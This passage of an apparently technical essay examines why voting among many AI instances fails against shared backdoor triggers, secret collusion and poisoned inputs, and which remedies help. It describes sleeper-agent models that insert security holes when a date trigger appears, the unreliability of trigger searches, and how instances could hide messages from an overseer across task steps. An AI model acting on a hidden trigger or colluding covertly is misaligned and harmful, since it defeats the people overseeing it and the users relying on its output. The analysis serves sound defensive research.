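A trigger that every copy of a model sees can make them all fail together. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Safety training did not remove the behaviour. If 20 copies of such a model all see the date, all 20 can change their behaviour on the same day. Partitioning the documents among instances helps against a trigger hidden in one document, because only one instance reads it, but doesn't help against a trigger in the shared prompt.

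Searching a model for planted triggers is unreliable. Maloyan took part in a competition to recover the triggers planted in a small model, Pythia-1.4B, from its weights. The best run found phrases whose output scored 0.987 out of 1 for similarity to the harmful target text. But the phrases themselves scored only 0.167 for similarity to the real triggers, compared with 0.14 for randomly chosen sentences. An auditor can therefore find many inputs that set off the behaviour without finding the one an attacker will use.

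Measuring the correlation between models' errors beforehand would not reveal a backdoor trigger. Backdoored copies may make ordinary mistakes at an ordinary rate on test questions, and fail together only when the trigger appears.

Agents can pass hidden messages only if they have a channel. Debate gives them one in every round, while isolated instances have none until the program combines their answers. Motwani and colleagues, in *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), found that models of the time had limited ability to hide messages from an overseer, although GPT-4 was clearly better than its predecessors. Current models are far more capable, so the result is little reassurance now. In a task with many steps, an instance could hide a message in its answer for the next step's instances to read, but the message can reach them only if at least part of that answer survives the vote.

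### Which remedies help

Using different models helps to some extent. Maloyan's panels resisted attacks better as they grew, and models from different developers are less likely to share a planted trigger. But which company made a model is a poor guide to whether it fails independently of the others. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven companies, the effective number of votes fell from 2.18 to 1.93. An operator would do better to measure which models fail together on questions like those the agent will face, and to check that the vote is more accurate than the best single model.

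Varying how the models run does little to stop them failing together. In Kohli's tests, rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels, or making the models' choices more random left the panel at 2.15 to 2.18 effective votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46 and lowered the vote's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen judge that differed only in their random seed. Adding the second copy to the panel added 0.11 effective votes.

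Randomly assigning documents to groups stops an attacker from choosing which groups to reach, but it does not make the models' own errors more independent. If 20 reports are split into five groups of four and three reports are poisoned, a random division puts the three in separate groups 56% of the time, and those groups can outvote the two clean ones. In the other 44% of cases, the poisoned reports reach at most two groups, so the clean groups win if they all agree. When each instance reads a single report, random assignment makes no difference because each poisoned report affects one vote wherever it is placed. As with noisy votes, the operator should randomize once and keep the result.

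Restricting the output to a few choices works well against hidden messages. A final decision of "approve" or "refuse" can carry at most one bit, so 20 decisions could pass on at most 20 bits, too few for a payment card number. The restriction doesn't prevent shared errors. Kohli's models could answer only with one of a few labels, and Manrique and colleagues' models chose from four options, yet models in each study converged on the same wrong answers. Restricting the output also doesn't stop copies of a model from responding to a common trigger, because a single word is enough to approve a payment.
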